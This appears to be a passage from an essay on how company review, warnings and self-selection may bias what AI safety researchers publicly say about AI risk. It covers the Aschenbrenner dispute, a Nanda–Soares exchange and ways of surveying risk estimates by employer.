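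These are the recollections of people who left, but a review process of this kind could mislead the public without being very strict, even if every published essay were honest and carefully argued. Suppose 100 safety researchers want to write about their jobs. Half think their work does good and half doubt it. If reviewers approve 90% of the favourable essays and 40% of the sceptical ones, the public sees 45 favourable and 20 sceptical essays, so 69% are favourable. If half of the doubters expect a refusal and never start writing, the share rises to 82%.

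A manager's warning to one employee can also discourage others from raising concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, said in 2024 that the company had formally warned him after he sent board members a memo criticising its security. OpenAI later fired him, accusing him of leaking information. He said the company told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but a colleague who heard only his might well have decided to keep quiet.

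Nanda and Soares disagreed about how much such limits reveal about a company. Nanda guessed that a researcher who called on a podcast for an end to the race would at first only be advised not to do it again, and would risk being fired only by repeatedly defying instructions. He saw this as normal caution in a large bureaucracy, where the staff who approve interviews are there to protect the company's image and their decisions are weak evidence of how its senior managers would handle a dangerous model.

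Soares thought the subject made this case different, because companies point to their alignment researchers to justify continuing. If those researchers have to leave out that they want the race to stop when they talk about their work in public, they are helping to mislead people. He suggested that a researcher warned about a remark should challenge the warning, so that senior managers would have to decide whether to allow the remark. Either answer would be informative. Their decision seems a better test than the first warning, which might come from someone who had never thought about the question.

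### Risk estimates by employer

A survey could avoid many of these problems by asking people anonymously how dangerous they think AI is, then comparing those at AI companies with those elsewhere. Published surveys rarely break down their results by employer. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 experts for the probability of an existential catastrophe, among other things. Seven broadly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI and two explicitly disagreed with it. But 17 people are too few to split by employer, and McLean chose them partly for their diversity of opinion. Nobody from MIRI, whose staff are among the most pessimistic in the field, was available.

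As a rough comparison, Nolan reports that the typical respondent to a larger survey of machine learning researchers, run by AI Impacts in 2022, saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Hubinger's estimate is at least twice that, and it covers only ten years. A person who works at an AI company can evidently be much more worried than the average researcher, but Hubinger has spent his career on the problem, and his estimate alone doesn't show what his colleagues believe.

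Even a large survey with a good breakdown would be hard to interpret, because people choose their employers partly because of their beliefs. Suppose 300 safety researchers are looking for work, and 100 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 100 at 30% and 100 at 60%. Those with higher estimates are less willing to work for an AI company, so the companies hire 60 from the 10% group, 40 from the 30% group and 10 from the 60% group. The average estimate is then about 22% inside the companies and 40% outside, although money has not changed anyone's mind.

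Self-selection can also hide a bias. If Anthropic's safety teams attract people who are unusually worried about AI, those people may give higher risk estimates than university researchers do, even if owning stock has lowered each person's estimate by several points.

Researchers could test for self-selection by surveying the same people before they join a company and again a few years later, although beliefs would also change with the news. Anthropic's donation match offers another test, because employees who joined before roughly mid-2024 reportedly get a much larger match. People hired a few months before and after that date probably arrived with similar views, but now have very different charitable stakes in the company's success. If the earlier hires were consistently less worried about AI, or more convinced that Anthropic does good, self-selection would be a much less likely explanation.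 There may be too few people in these groups to detect a small difference, and Anthropic would have to let them answer.
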